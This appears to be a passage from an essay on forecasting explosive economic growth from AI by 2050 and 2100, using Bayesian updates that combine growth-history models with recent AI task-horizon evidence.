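A month of evidence about AI can change a forecast more than a decade of growth statistics does. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI system could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours. On 8 May a preview of an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert had forecast for the end of the year.

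A growth-based probability can still serve as a starting point that we update with that evidence. If the AI evidence is four times as likely in a world where explosive growth arrives by 2050 as in one where it does not, the odds of explosive growth by 2050 rise fourfold. The table compares this with much stronger evidence, which raises the odds fiftyfold.

| Chance of explosive growth by 2050 from growth history | After evidence that raises the odds fourfold | After evidence that raises them fiftyfold |
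|---|---|---|
| 7%, mostly frontier record | 23% | 79% |
| 20%, middle weights | 50% | 93% |
| 36%, mostly world record | 69% | 97% |

With moderate evidence, the forecast is still 23% using one record and 69% using the other. With strong evidence, the choice of record matters much less. People who disagree about the probability of transformative AI by 2050 may therefore disagree about history, about how much recent progress in AI proves, or both.

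Growth history is also a check on overconfidence. None of the three forecasts gives more than 70% by 2050, so anyone who claims 90% needs strong evidence from AI itself. Reaching 90% by 2100 from growth history alone would require putting more than four-fifths of the weight on Roodman's curve, which has overpredicted growth for decades. A forecast below 1% by 2100 requires giving the accelerating models less than about 2% of the weight. With Davidson's method, it requires near certainty that sufficient AI won't arrive, or near certainty that explosive growth won't follow.

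Growth history provides very little information about dates within the next decade. The three sets of weights give a 2% to 11% chance of explosive growth by 2036. Even these figures are probably too high, because both accelerating models start in 2019 and growth has not sped up since. In 2021 Davidson took the absence of Nordhaus's warning signs as a reason to doubt that growth would explode within about twenty years. This evidence about growth bears only weakly on when companies will build the technology. If the AI Futures Project's researchers are right about 2028, the world economy could still be growing by about 3% that year.
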